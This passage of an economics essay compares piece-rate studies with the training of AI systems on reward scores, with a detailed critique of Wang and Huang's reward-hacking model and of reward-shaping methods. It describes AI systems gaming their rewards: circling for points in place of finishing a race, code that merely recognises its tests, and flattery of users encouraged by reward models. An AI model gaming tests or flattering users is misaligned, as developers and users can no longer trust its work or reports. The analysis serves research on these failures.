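Piece rates gave installers at Safelite, an American car-glass company, a strong incentive to rush, and the switch from hourly pay raised output per worker by 44 percent. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear 2000) reports that the company's profits also rose, which would be surprising if many of the windshields had leaked. Installers had to refit faulty windshields at their own expense. According to Living Economics, a teaching website, poor work was easy to detect and a computer system showed which installer had done each job.

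Safelite's installers also had a lot of idle time. In Hall, Lazear and Madigan's business-school case *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, the chief executive points out that fitting a windshield takes about an hour and that installers spent two and a half hours of an eight-hour day fitting them, and asks what they did with the rest. They must have spent some of it travelling, but installers who fill idle hours can fit more windshields without rushing any of them.

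Wanlida, one of the firms in the Fujian experiment, had taken part in a different one shortly before. In *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*, Hossain and List (2009) offered weekly bonuses to 165 of its workers over about six months, mainly to test whether the wording of the offer mattered. The workers were on fixed wages and either made DVD players and digital photo frames in teams or inspected such products individually. They received 80 yuan, more than a fifth of the best-paid worker's weekly salary, for each week in which average hourly output reached a target. Some workers read that they would receive the bonus if they met the target, and others that their pay would fall by 80 yuan if they did not. Both versions raised output, and the threat of a loss raised team output by about 1 percent more.

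Hossain and List found no sign that workers gave up quality for quantity. Managers could see quality, and the weekly records listed the defective units for each team or inspector. The bonus did not penalize defects, so if visibility protected quality, it did so through what workers expected their managers to do later.

Visibility is a natural explanation for the different results, since both experiments took place at the same firm with the same kind of base pay, but the bonuses also differed. Hossain and List paid a lump sum for reaching a weekly target, so a team safely above it earned nothing extra by working faster. In the later experiment, each additional unit raised pay. A lump sum for an easily reached target may put less pressure on quality, so the different results could be due to visibility, the type of bonus, or both.

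### When output pay improved quality

Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, found that piece rates raised quality. They hired temporary workers through an agency to pack fundraising letters for a charity over two days. They paid 35 workers a flat $9 an hour and 31 workers $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope. None knew they were in an experiment. The workers matched letters to address labels, inserted the right materials and then checked each name against a long list. The checking was dull and slowed them down.

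The piece-rate workers packed slightly fewer envelopes per hour, 13 versus 14, but the difference could easily be chance. They made 0.20 errors per envelope on the checking task, compared with 0.49 for the hourly workers. They also made fewer serious errors, such as putting a letter in an envelope addressed to someone else, although that difference is only borderline significant after adjusting for workers' characteristics.

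Al-Ubaydli and colleagues explain this by what workers infer from the pay scheme. A temporary worker doesn't know how closely a new employer checks the work. An employer who pays by the piece has to count each person's output, and a worker may reasonably suspect that an employer who counts carefully also inspects carefully. The piece rate then both rewards speed and makes the worker afraid of being caught doing poor work.

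A laboratory experiment tested the explanation, with students playing managers and workers. Some managers could detect poor quality and fine the worker, while others could not, and workers did not know which kind they had. Workers chose a quality of 1 or 2. When a computer picked the pay scheme at random, so that the choice revealed nothing about the manager, average quality was 1.2 under a piece rate and 1.5 under flat pay, which is the usual multitask result. When managers picked the scheme themselves, those who could detect poor quality mostly chose piece rates and the others almost never did. Average quality was then 1.8 under a piece rate and 1.3 under flat pay.

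The piece-rate workers in the envelope experiment may have taken more care out of gratitude for higher pay, since at normal speed they made about $10.60 an hour. To test this, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues paid another group $18 an hour when the market wage was $9. That group worked hardly any faster. It made fewer errors on the checking task, 0.33 per envelope compared with 0.52, but the difference was at best marginally significant. Gratitude may account for some of the gain in quality, but the piece rate produced a larger gain at a far lower cost.

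The laboratory result is convincing about the mechanism. The field result is a weaker test of whether piece rates divert effort from quality, because the piece rate did not raise output. Workers' belief that their employer is watching may also fade once they learn how little it checks.

### Racing for passengers in Santiago

Before 2007, most bus drivers in Santiago, Chile, earned a share of each fare, while others drove similar routes for a fixed wage. Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz (2015) compared the two groups in *The War for the Fare*. Drivers paid by the passenger had 67 percent more accidents per kilometre, but their passengers waited 13 percent less time for a bus.

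Waits fell because drivers cared about the gap to the bus in front. If buses arrive μ minutes apart on average and the gaps have variance σ², a passenger who arrives at a random moment waits μ/2 + σ²/(2μ) minutes on average. With a bus exactly every 10 minutes, the average wait is 5 minutes. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 18 minutes, the same number of buses gives an average wait of 8.2 minutes, because more people arrive during the long gaps. A driver who follows closely behind another bus finds few passengers at the stops, so pay per passenger discourages bunching. Drivers bought information about the gaps from people known as *sapos* (frogs), who stood at bus stops and noted arrival times.

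The same motive led to racing. In a survey for the 2005 version of the study, Johnson and colleagues found that 63 percent of drivers paid per passenger always tried to overtake the bus in front when two were travelling together. Pay per passenger thus improved the spacing of buses but reduced safety, neither of which it measured. Drivers were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of pay, so differences between companies in vehicles or recruitment could explain part of the gap in accidents.

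The buyer of a bad clock can complain to the firm that made it, but many victims of a bus accident are pedestrians or other motorists who have no contract with the bus company. A bus company that considered only its fares and costs might therefore accept a pay scheme that is bad for the city.

### Can poor work be traced to the worker?

These cases suggest that output pay lowers quality when nobody can trace poor work to the person who did it. To include this in the model, let π be the expected penalty that a worker avoids by adding a unit of effort to quality. π is larger when the employer is more likely to find a fault and identify who made it, and when the penalty for a fault is larger. The worker's second condition then becomes C₂ = π instead of C₂ = 0.

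In the original worked example, with a piece rate α and a penalty π, effort on quality is 1 + (4/3)(π − α/2). It falls below its fixed-wage level of 1 only if the penalty is less than half the piece rate, so a higher piece rate needs a higher penalty to protect quality.

| Case | Could poor work be traced? | Likely cost to the worker | Quality under output pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian, flat base wage | No | None | Fell |
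| Fujian, piece-rate base pay | No | None | No clear change |
| Safelite | Yes, to the installer | Unpaid repair | Apparently held |
| Wanlida teams and inspectors | Yes, to the team or inspector | Managers' displeasure | Held |
| Envelope packing | Yes, but workers could not be sure | Loss of future work | Rose |
| Santiago buses | Accidents yes, risky driving mostly no | A fraction of the harm | Safety fell |

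Traceability readily explains four of the six rows. Explaining the piece-rate factories in Fujian also requires the argument about earlier pay. Traceability isn't enough in Santiago, where everyone knows who was driving when a bus crashed. Risky overtaking usually ends safely, and when it doesn't, most of the harm falls on someone else, so π is small for the driver. A World Bank blog post therefore concludes that drivers should still be paid by the passenger but be liable for the people they hit. Few drivers could pay the damages for a death, so in practice the bus company would need to be liable too.

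Delay also reduces π. *Non-linear Incentives and Worker Productivity and Earnings* (Freeman, Huang and Li, 2019) studies a Chinese insurance firm that sharply raised its agents' sales targets and rewards in 2015. Agents sold more of the favoured life insurance, but some of the extra sales were poor-quality ones that customers later cancelled. The firm presumably knew who had sold each policy, but it learned of the problem only after the sale had counted towards a target.

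The cleanest comparison comes from academic publishing, because it involves two parts of one job. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor paid referees of the *Journal of Public Economics* for submitting their reports on time. According to Hong and colleagues, the referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter, though a shorter report isn't always worse.

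Hong and colleagues cite several field experiments in which pay for quantity did not reduce quality, though others have found a trade-off. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues point out that researchers need good records of quality to detect neglect, and that managers can usually use those records too. Studies with good data therefore tend to come from workplaces where neglect is least likely. The Fujian experiment avoided this problem by using secret inspections, so it is more informative than its sample of 126 workers would suggest.

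### What the records leave out

None of these studies measured what piece rates do to investment. The Fujian experiment could hardly have done so, because Hong and colleagues deliberately chose simple jobs that needed little training and that people did alone. Workers had few skills to build and little opportunity to help coworkers, and they were told in their bonus letters that the scheme would be short. Nobody recorded whether they treated tools or machines more roughly during the bonus hours.

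Hossain and List followed workers for months, long enough for wear or lost skills to begin to show, but their weekly records covered only output, hours and defects. Their team bonuses might have encouraged people to help slower colleagues, since everyone in a team shared the same output rate. An individual piece rate discourages such help, because workers lose money for each minute they spend training a newcomer.

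Safelite's repair rule would not catch such losses either. A faulty windshield can be traced to its installer, but wear on a shared machine builds up over many shifts, and it is hard to tell how much each worker caused. The benefit of teaching a newcomer appears in the newcomer's output, not the teacher's. On-board computers made it possible to trace some of how drivers treated their trucks, but an employer would need a different instrument for each kind of neglect, and no instrument exists for some kinds.

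Piece rates can also lead workers to neglect their own health. *Piece Rate, Productivity, and Occupational Health in the Global Economy* (Davis 2021), a study of Cambodian garment factories, notes that research has linked piece rates to more accidents and injuries among workers. Some workers apparently take these risks even though an injury is easy to trace to the worker who suffers it, and that worker bears much of the harm. They may underestimate the danger, or need the money this week more than they fear an injury later.

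## Does the multitask model describe an AI system trained on a score?

A factory worker on a piece rate gets tired, worries about a bad week and can quit for another job. The multitask model accounts for all three, but none has an obvious counterpart in an AI system trained by reward. The model can still describe such a system if its prediction that unmeasured work gets neglected doesn't depend on them.

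### Matching the parts

The designer corresponds to the principal, the system to the agent, reward to pay, and whatever the scorer records to the performance measure. A limit on computation replaces the cost of effort. A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, which are fragments of words, and developers cap the number of tokens or steps it may use on a job. A token used on one part of the job is not available for another, so the cap forces a trade-off between tasks, as tiredness does for a teacher.

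Under a fixed cap, a thousand tokens use the same share of the budget whichever task they go to. The home contractor was in the same situation, because effort on one task was a perfect substitute for effort on the other. If reward alone shaped the system's behaviour, and the reward measured only one task, the system would use all its tokens on that task.

This result does not require an agent that dislikes effort. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a company whose owner gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a "proxy score", for example by passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The agent never tires and has no reason to leave capacity idle, but it values both the firm's profit and the proxy score, so it diverts capacity until one more unit would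 add as much to profit as to the score. The owner therefore gets less useful work than the capacity could have produced.

Tidying code competes with passing tests only when tokens are scarce. A system that has passed every test with half its tokens left neither loses nor gains reward by tidying its code, so whether it does so depends on its earlier training. If the designer also deducts a little reward for each token to save money, tidying lowers the reward and the system behaves like a worker who dislikes effort.

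The result does not depend on risk aversion either, as the worked example without noise showed. Training averages over many attempts, so noise in the score slows learning, but nobody has to compensate the system for bearing it.

An employer has to set the fixed sum β high enough for a worker to accept the job, but a system in training cannot turn the job down. Adding the same constant to the reward for every attempt has no effect on training, which depends on which attempts score better than others. The designer therefore doesn't pay for neglect through wages, but still loses what the system could have produced with the misdirected tokens.

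The incentive strength α does not carry over well to an AI system trained on a score. An employer can weaken an incentive by cutting a piece rate, but a designer cannot do the same by scaling down every reward, because the highest-scoring behaviour stays the same. Giving every attempt the same reward, the equivalent of a fixed wage, would teach the system nothing and leave its earlier training in place. To weaken the incentive, a designer has to train less on the score or combine it with other rewards.

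Reward also has a more lasting effect than pay. In Kenya, the schools' advantage on the prize formula disappeared when the prizes stopped. Training changes the system itself, so the new behaviour continues when people use the system without scoring it.

### How the idea reached AI

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the 1991 model to the design of rewards. They start with contracts, which nearly always have gaps because the people who write them cannot foresee everything, detail takes effort, and courts cannot verify some facts. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons, except that the third obstacle is technical, because nobody yet knows how to turn some goals into a reward that a system can learn from.

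Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system's goal can conflict with its designer's even though the designer chooses the reward, because training follows the reward as written, which may differ from what the designer meant. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system circled around targets that earned points and never finished the race.

Their example of neglect is a self-driving car. A designer can reliably reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can reward it only unreliably for making room for other drivers. The designer may then need to reward speed less than would otherwise be best, so that the unreliable reward for making room still has an effect.

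Employers are also protected by the care people take over things their contracts do not mention, and a reward does not supply that care. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path, but a person whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around it, because breaking it could lead to a pay deduction, a bad reputation or embarrassment. In the multitask model, this care is part of the work that people do without a bonus. How much of this work an AI system does depends on its earlier training. A language model learns from a great deal of human writing before it receives any reward, so it starts with more information about what people object to than a robot trained only on boxes.

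Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argued that machine learning would widen the gap between how well we can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Large-scale trial and error can discover what persuades voters, because the results soon show, but it cannot discover in the same way what helps them choose well. Christiano feared that society would gradually pursue measurable proxies, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes.

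The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear does not fit the large, mostly economic literature on agency failures. That literature includes the multitask model, which predicts a drift towards measured goals, so his objection applies more to the size of the harm than to its direction. In that model, at worst nobody does the neglected task, which usually falls well short of a catastrophe.

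The further a neglected quality can fall, the worse the outcome can be. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a robot acting in a world with L attributes that a person values, under a reward that covers only J of them. Resources are limited, so the robot cannot keep raising one attribute without eventually lowering another. The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles into a stable state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could earn more reward by slightly lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, so the world would not yet have settled.

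They illustrate the problem with a service that recommends content. Its owner values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the reward covers only the first two. Limited attention keeps the sum of the squares of all four at or below 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, that diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and that none can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources to the two rewarded items, the total rises from 16 to 20, when all four stand at 5, and then falls to 14.1, below where it started, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

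Their second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, some omitted attribute must be able to fall very far, and the drawbacks of pushing any attribute to extremes must eventually outweigh the benefits. Neglected investment can cause a limited loss, as when a system never builds a tool and its designer has to do without it, or a much larger one, as when a system patches a program carelessly for months and ruins software that took years to write.

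*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the worry to very capable systems. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and yields valuable results, much as stopping the recommendation service at 20 would.

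### Wang and Huang's proof

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, bring the multitask model closest to current AI training. "Reward hacking" usually means getting a high reward without serving the reward's purpose. They use the term more broadly for any shift of effort towards what the evaluation measures, including the neglect of useful work that results.

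They begin with axioms that they think no alignment researcher could deny:

- The quality of a piece of work has several dimensions, N in all.
- The evaluation registers only K of them, where K is less than N.
- The system's division of effort responds to the evaluation.
- The system has a finite budget of effort, B.

A fifth axiom, about tools, matters only for a later result.

The principal values dimension i at wᵢ per unit, and the evaluation rewards it at rᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the principal's real aims, which the system may have partly absorbed. The system then behaves as if each dimension had an *effective weight*:

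- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a scored dimension
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unscored dimension

Effort on each dimension has diminishing returns, and the system divides its token budget so that one more token would add the same weighted quality on any dimension.

Proposition 1 compares this division with the ideal one, which uses the true values. An unscored dimension has an effective weight of 1 − λ times its true value, and every scored dimension has a larger multiple. Suppose an unscored dimension received more than its ideal amount of effort. Its last token would then bring a smaller return than in the ideal division. For balance, the last token spent on every other dimension would also have to bring a smaller return, especially on the scored ones, whose weights are inflated. Returns fall as tokens are added, so every dimension would receive more than its ideal amount, which would exceed the budget.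 The same reasoning rules out exactly the ideal amount if every dimension receives some effort. Under that condition, an unscored dimension therefore receives less than its ideal amount.

Suppose an AI system has 10,000 tokens for writing a program. The principal values correctness and ease of maintenance equally, but the evaluation scores only correctness, at its true value. Spending e thousand tokens on either quality produces 2√e units of it.

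| λ | Tokens on correctness | Tokens on maintainability | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideal) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 8.94 |
| 0.5 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 8.49 |
| 0.9 | 9,901 | 99 | 6.92 |

At λ = 0.5, effort on maintainability falls by 60 percent but value falls by only 5 percent, because the first tokens spent on maintainability are the most useful. The proposition shows that neglect occurs, but a designer also needs to know whether it reduces value by much.

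The proof is sound, but it needs more than the axioms, which require only that effort respond to the evaluation. The proof also assumes that the system divides its budget optimally for the effective weights. Wang and Huang defend this assumption as a description of behaviour, which one could test by checking whether a system's choices are consistent across different budgets. They also assume that whatever the evaluation does not drive follows the principal's true values exactly, but earlier training might have taught the system other values.

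### Predicting which qualities suffer

An employer seldom knows how strongly tasks compete for a worker's effort, but an AI designer can often test the scorer directly. In much AI training the scorer is a *reward model*, a program that has learned from human judgements to score answers, and the designer can measure how its score responds to each quality of an answer. Wang and Huang therefore define a *distortion index*, Dᵢ, as a quality's effective weight divided by its true value. Designers could calculate it before releasing a system.

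For instance, people who judge answers may find it hard to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one. The reward model will then give too much weight to pleasing the user, so that dimension will have a high index and the system will flatter the user.

Wang and Huang also state that a scored dimension receives more effort than it should exactly when its index is above 1. This does not follow from their model, because only relative weights matter when the budget is fixed. For example, three dimensions might be equally valuable, with λ at 0.5 and a budget of 9,000 tokens. If the evaluation rewards them at 3, 1.2 and 0, their indices are 2, 1.1 and 0.5. Using the same 2√e, they receive about 6,600, 2,000 and 400 tokens. The second dimension gets 2,000 tokens instead of its ideal 3,000, even though its index is above 1, because the first dimension's weight is inflated much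 more. In this example, a dimension receives more effort than it should only when its index is above 1.35.

The index also covers only the qualities that someone thought to list. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, implemented the index in software and proposed a test. A researcher would leave one quality out of the evaluation, calculate the index, train a system against the resulting reward model and see whether the predicted quality declines. This experiment was still planned when Nadaf published the software in April 2026.

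### Does one overall score leave most qualities out?

Wang and Huang argue that a designer cannot avoid neglect by having one capable evaluator read everything the system did and give an overall mark. They reason that a single number provides only one dimension of feedback (K = 1), which leaves almost all of quality unregulated, however sophisticated the evaluator is.

Their own equations contradict this. Suppose the evaluator in the programming example added correctness and maintainability, each at its true value, and reported only the total. Each effective weight would equal the true value, and the system would split its tokens evenly at any λ, so reporting a single number would cause no distortion. An evaluator that reported ten statistics about test results would still leave maintainability unscored.

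Wang and Huang point out that a system trained on a single score is free to make any change that does not affect the score. If the weights are right, though, the principal is indifferent to those trade-offs, because the principal also values the qualities as a single total. K should therefore count the qualities that affect the score, and their weights matter as much as their number.

Nadaf tested an existing reward model that outputs a single number and found that such a score can respond to several kinds of quality. The model scored pairs of answers chosen to test helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity, and the average gap between the two scores ranged from 4.5 units for correctness to 9.4 for safety. However, largely the same internal components contributed to the score in all four categories, so the model may respond to one general impression of a good answer rather than to each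 quality separately.

That possibility suggests a better objection to overall scores, which is that different characteristics of an output can raise the same measurement. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) models a designer whose rewards depend on features coarser than the output itself. For example, a correct repair and code that merely recognises the tests both raise the number of tests passed, so no weight on that number will separate them. In the model, some outputs cannot be obtained with any reward, and a larger computing budget produces more output without widening the choice of mixtures of characteristics.

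An evaluator that reads a whole program can judge some of its maintainability, but it cannot watch an engineer try to extend the program next year. Any real overall score will therefore ignore some qualities and misjudge the value of others, which makes Proposition 1 relevant to such scores.

### Do more tools make the neglect worse?

Wang and Huang's other main result concerns systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Their fifth axiom is that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality (whether the system used it properly) and that a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools add another (whether it passed the right output from one to the other). If every pair counts, 10 tools add at least 55 dimensions and 100 add at least 5,050.

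Suppose a designer can evaluate ten dimensions per tool. That covers all the dimensions with 10 tools, about a fifth of them with 100 and 2 percent with 1,000. Coverage falls towards zero whenever the number of dimensions evaluated grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang conclude from this that reward hacking gets worse without limit.

Whether falling coverage makes neglect worse depends on how the reward weights change. The fall in coverage alone does not show that neglect gets worse, because the distortion index of an unscored dimension is 1 − λ however many tools there are, and Proposition 1 compares a system only with the ideal, not with a system that has fewer tools. The table compares two cases, both with equally valuable dimensions, λ = 0.5 and the same 2√e as before. In the first, each scored dimension keeps a reward weight equal to its true value.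 In the second, the total reward weight stays the same, so it concentrates on fewer dimensions as coverage falls.

| Share of dimensions scored | Loss of value, weight per scored dimension constant | Loss of value, total weight constant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

If each scored dimension has a constant weight, the principal's loss shrinks as fewer dimensions are scored. When very few are scored, nearly all dimensions have the same effective weight relative to their true value, so the system divides its budget nearly as the principal would want. Holmström and Milgrom's contractor does the same on a fixed wage. If the total weight is constant instead, the system spends nearly its whole budget on the few dimensions that are scored.

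Training often resembles the second case. If the whole reward for a software job depends on the tests, adding tools does not weaken the tests' influence. Wang and Huang may therefore be right about many real systems, but they need a further assumption about how strongly the reward encourages the qualities it measures. They predict that giving the same model more tools will reduce its quality on unscored dimensions. They have not tested this prediction, though doing so would be informative.

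The number of dimensions, N, also depends partly on how an analyst divides up quality, as Wang and Huang accept. Splitting one dimension into twenty trivial ones would reduce measured coverage without changing what the system does. An evaluator that reads the full record of a job also covers many interactions between tools at once, so the work of evaluation need not increase with every pair of tools.

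Wang and Huang conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, a system would use part of its budget for manipulation, making its work harder to judge, so greater capability could leave the principal worse off. This rests on the assumption that evaluation does not improve as systems become more capable. That assumption is doubtful where the evaluators are themselves AI models, since they may improve at a similar rate.

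### What if training on scored skills improves unscored ones?

Careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so an evaluation that measures only accuracy will also encourage coherence. Wang and Huang account for this overlap and argue that it reduces neglect but does not eliminate it, as long as some unscored dimension is not perfectly tied to the scored ones.

That is a claim about the ideal division of effort. A designer deciding whether to train on a score needs instead to compare the system before and after training. Suppose the programming system divided its 10,000 tokens evenly before training and spends only 2,000 of them on maintainability afterwards. If nothing else changed, maintainability would fall from 4.47 to 2.83. But if training on correctness also taught the system to write better code in general, each token might achieve more. If the system achieved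 about 60 percent more maintainability with the same number of tokens, that would make up for the smaller share. If it achieved 100 percent more, maintainability would rise to 5.66, even though the system would still neglect it by the standard of Proposition 1.

In Andhra Pradesh, gains in language and maths also carried over to the unrewarded subjects, because the teachers' bonuses led to changes in the students' abilities. Reward training instead changes the abilities of the agent, which here is the AI system, and the 1991 model holds the agent's abilities fixed.

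The spillover can also be harmful. Pinter cites research on misaligned behaviour that spreads beyond the training task. The net effect of training on a score therefore depends on how much effort it diverts, how much general skill it teaches and what other behaviour spreads with that skill. Wang and Huang's equations include only the diverted effort.

Like the 1991 model, their model also covers a single period, so it cannot show how the value of a tool for later jobs depends on the time horizon, or whether a progress score would discourage the system from building it.

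## When does a score for visible progress give no credit for exploring or building tools?

A reward can miss the value of a tool for two reasons. With a *short horizon*, the tool helps later in the same job, but training credits each step only with what follows soon after it. With a *missing measure*, the tool helps outside the job, where nothing records the benefit. Notes for the next job, scripts that other projects could reuse and code that is easy to extend all have much of their value outside the job.

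Rewarding the final result addresses the problem of a short horizon, because a tool that improves the result raises the reward for the whole attempt, including the steps that built the tool. It does not help when the benefit of exploring or building tools isn't measured at all.

### Building a tool

Suppose a job lasts ten steps and a system can produce one unit of output per step. It can instead spend the first two steps building a tool that raises output to 1.5 units per step. Producing throughout gives 10 units, while building the tool first gives 12 units over the remaining eight steps.

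If training credits each step only with its own output, producing earns 1 and building earns 0, so the system never builds. If training counts the output of H steps, building gives 1.5(H − 2) and producing gives H, so building is better only when H is more than six.

Training methods can also shorten the horizon gradually, with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps later counts for γᵏ of its full value. In this example, building still has the higher total discounted reward when γ is 0.95 (9.1 versus 8.0), but producing does when γ is 0.8 (4.5 versus 4.0).

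Now suppose the job lasts only five steps, but twenty later jobs of the same length could use the tool. Building it lowers the first job's result from 5 units to 4.5 and raises each later job's result by 2.5, or 50 units in all. Rewarding the final result of each job therefore trains the system not to build the tool, even if all five steps count.

### Trying an unknown method

Suppose instead that a familiar method yields 1 unit per step. An untried method has a 0.25 probability of yielding 3 units at every step, and otherwise yields nothing. One trial shows whether it works. A system that looks one step ahead never tries the new method, because its average yield of 0.75 is less than a certain 1. Over ten steps, a system that tries it once ends with 30 units if the method works, or 9 if it fails and the system goes back to the familiar method. The average is 14.25, compared with 10 for never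 trying. Exploring here needs a much shorter horizon than building did, since a trial raises the average total even over two steps (2.25 compared with 2).

Counting every step may still not be enough because of how training compares attempts. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) describes *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) as the basis of most recent training of AI agents. In GRPO, the system makes a group of attempts at the same task. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes attempts with positive results more likely.

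Suppose a model trains on many ten-step jobs, and half of the attempts at each job try a new method that works in a quarter of the jobs. Where the method works, attempts that use it produce 30 units and the others produce 10, and GRPO converts these totals to +1 and −1. Where it fails, attempts that use it produce 9 units and the others 10, which become −1 and +1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a gain of 20 counts the same as a loss of 1. Exploring scores −1 in three jobs out of four, so the training discourages it even though it raises average output by 4.25 units. A designer can avoid this by leaving out the division, but then a few jobs with large rewards can dominate the training.

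### Potential-based reward shaping

Designers have long used *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards for progress to speed up learning. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the system for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

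The slides explain a solution by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns every state s of the task a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When γ is 1, the extra rewards along any path add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because the potentials in between cancel. A bicycle that completes a circle therefore earns no net extra reward. If the task always ends in a state with zero potential, the total is −Φ(start) whatever the system does, so the best way of behaving stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best behaviour in some tasks.

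Because of this guarantee, shaping also cannot make a tool worthwhile if its benefits fall outside the original reward. It can still help a system find a tool that the reward already makes worthwhile.

### Scoring a step by the value it leaves behind

A potential helps most when it equals the true value of each state, which is the most total reward the system can still earn from there. In the ten-step tool example, the starting state is worth 12. If the system produces first, it gets one unit of output and can earn at most 10.5 in the remaining nine steps, by building the tool and then producing for seven steps. Producing first therefore scores 1 + 10.5 − 12 = −0.5. Building first yields no output but leaves a state worth 12, so it scores 0 + 12 − 12 = 0, and a system that looks only one step ahead now builds the tool.

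The scores also change when it is too late for the tool to pay.

| Steps left, no tool started | Score for producing | Score for starting the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The same method works for exploration. The starting state in that example is worth 14.25, and using the familiar method first scores −0.5. Trying the new method scores 15.75 if it works and −5.25 if it fails, for an expected score of zero. A single failed trial therefore looks like a bad mistake, and only the average over many jobs shows that trying was right. The potential must also depend on what the system has learned, because one based only on completed work would give the state after a failed trial the same value as if the system had never tried the method.

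Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, explain why shaping alone does not exploit this shortcut. A training method that still counts many later steps will keep trying to learn from them, even when the score for the next step already contains everything it needs. Cheng and colleagues therefore also shorten the horizon, then lengthen it as training proceeds so that errors in the designer's valuation matter less and less.

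To use the true value as the potential, the designer has to work out what each state is worth. Valuing a half-built tool is like valuing the baker's half-worn oven. It requires knowing the best way to finish the job, which is what the system was supposed to learn.

A rough valuation may be enough if it puts the states in the right order. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten positions, where the best plan is always to move right even though one of those moves carries a penalty. They valued the positions by the average results of an agent that moved at random. Training with those values found the best plan when the discount factor was cut to half its normal value or less. Training with values from a short-sighted agent failed at half the normal discount factor, although that agent collected more reward from the starting position than the random one did.

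The same thing happens in the tool example. Suppose the values come from the average results of an agent that tosses a coin to choose between producing and building until the tool is finished. Building first then leads to 11.5 units in total and producing first to 10.5, so a one-step learner builds. If the values come instead from an agent that never builds, a half-built tool adds nothing. Building first then scores −1 and producing first scores 0, so the one-step learner never builds. Designers who estimate the value of unfinished work from the records of systems that rarely build tools would therefore train the next system to neglect building tools too.

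Some designers choose a short horizon on purpose. In *MONA* (2025), the system learns to maximise the reward for its next step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. It gets no credit for the later results themselves, so it has no reason to learn a long strategy that the overseer can't understand. Building a tool or testing an unknown method therefore earns credit only if the overseer can see in advance why it would be useful.

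### Paying for the activity itself

Giving a flat credit for each building step is much easier than valuing the state that step leads to. Suppose the credit is 1.2. Producing yields 1, so a one-step learner builds. If the tool works, producing then yields 1.5, and the learner switches to producing after two building steps, so the credit happens to give the right result. But if the tool is useless, producing still yields 1, and the learner keeps building forever. A longer horizon does not correct this, because ten building steps yield 12 and ten producing steps yield 10. With a credit above 1.5, a one-step learner would keep building even after making a good tool.

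*SEARL* (2026) describes a real training scheme that rewards a system for creating a new tool that meets a required format, as well as for tool calls that run successfully and for a correct final answer. Meeting the format means that other programs can call the tool, but not that it saves any work. Exploration bonuses, which reward a system for trying unfamiliar things, have the same problem.

In other training runs, systems have explored too much rather than too little. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports on systems trained to edit video with both a score for each step and a reward for the finished result. With a fixed weight on the step score, the systems learned to keep gathering evidence with tools, and late in training they often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing that weight to zero partway through training solved the problem. With this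 change, the average score on Fine Cut, the type of task that was hardest to improve, rose by 0.141 over the untrained system, compared with 0.050 when training rewarded only the result. The two methods did about equally well on the other three types of task.

*Stop Summation* (2025) found a similar effect in mathematical reasoning. When training rewarded the sum of all the step scores, the model wrote more and more general thinking steps and fewer that solved the problem. Some of the thinking may have been useful exploration, but it earned reward whether or not a solution followed.

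Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, also uses temporary credit. Its K2.5 model can divide a job among several copies of itself, but early in training it tended to do everything in sequence. Moonshot added one reward for launching copies and another for copies that finished their work. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the weights on both rewards fall to zero over training, so that the model cannot keep earning reward for launching copies it does not need. Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to check how much the extra rewards contributed.

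### How developers build progress scores

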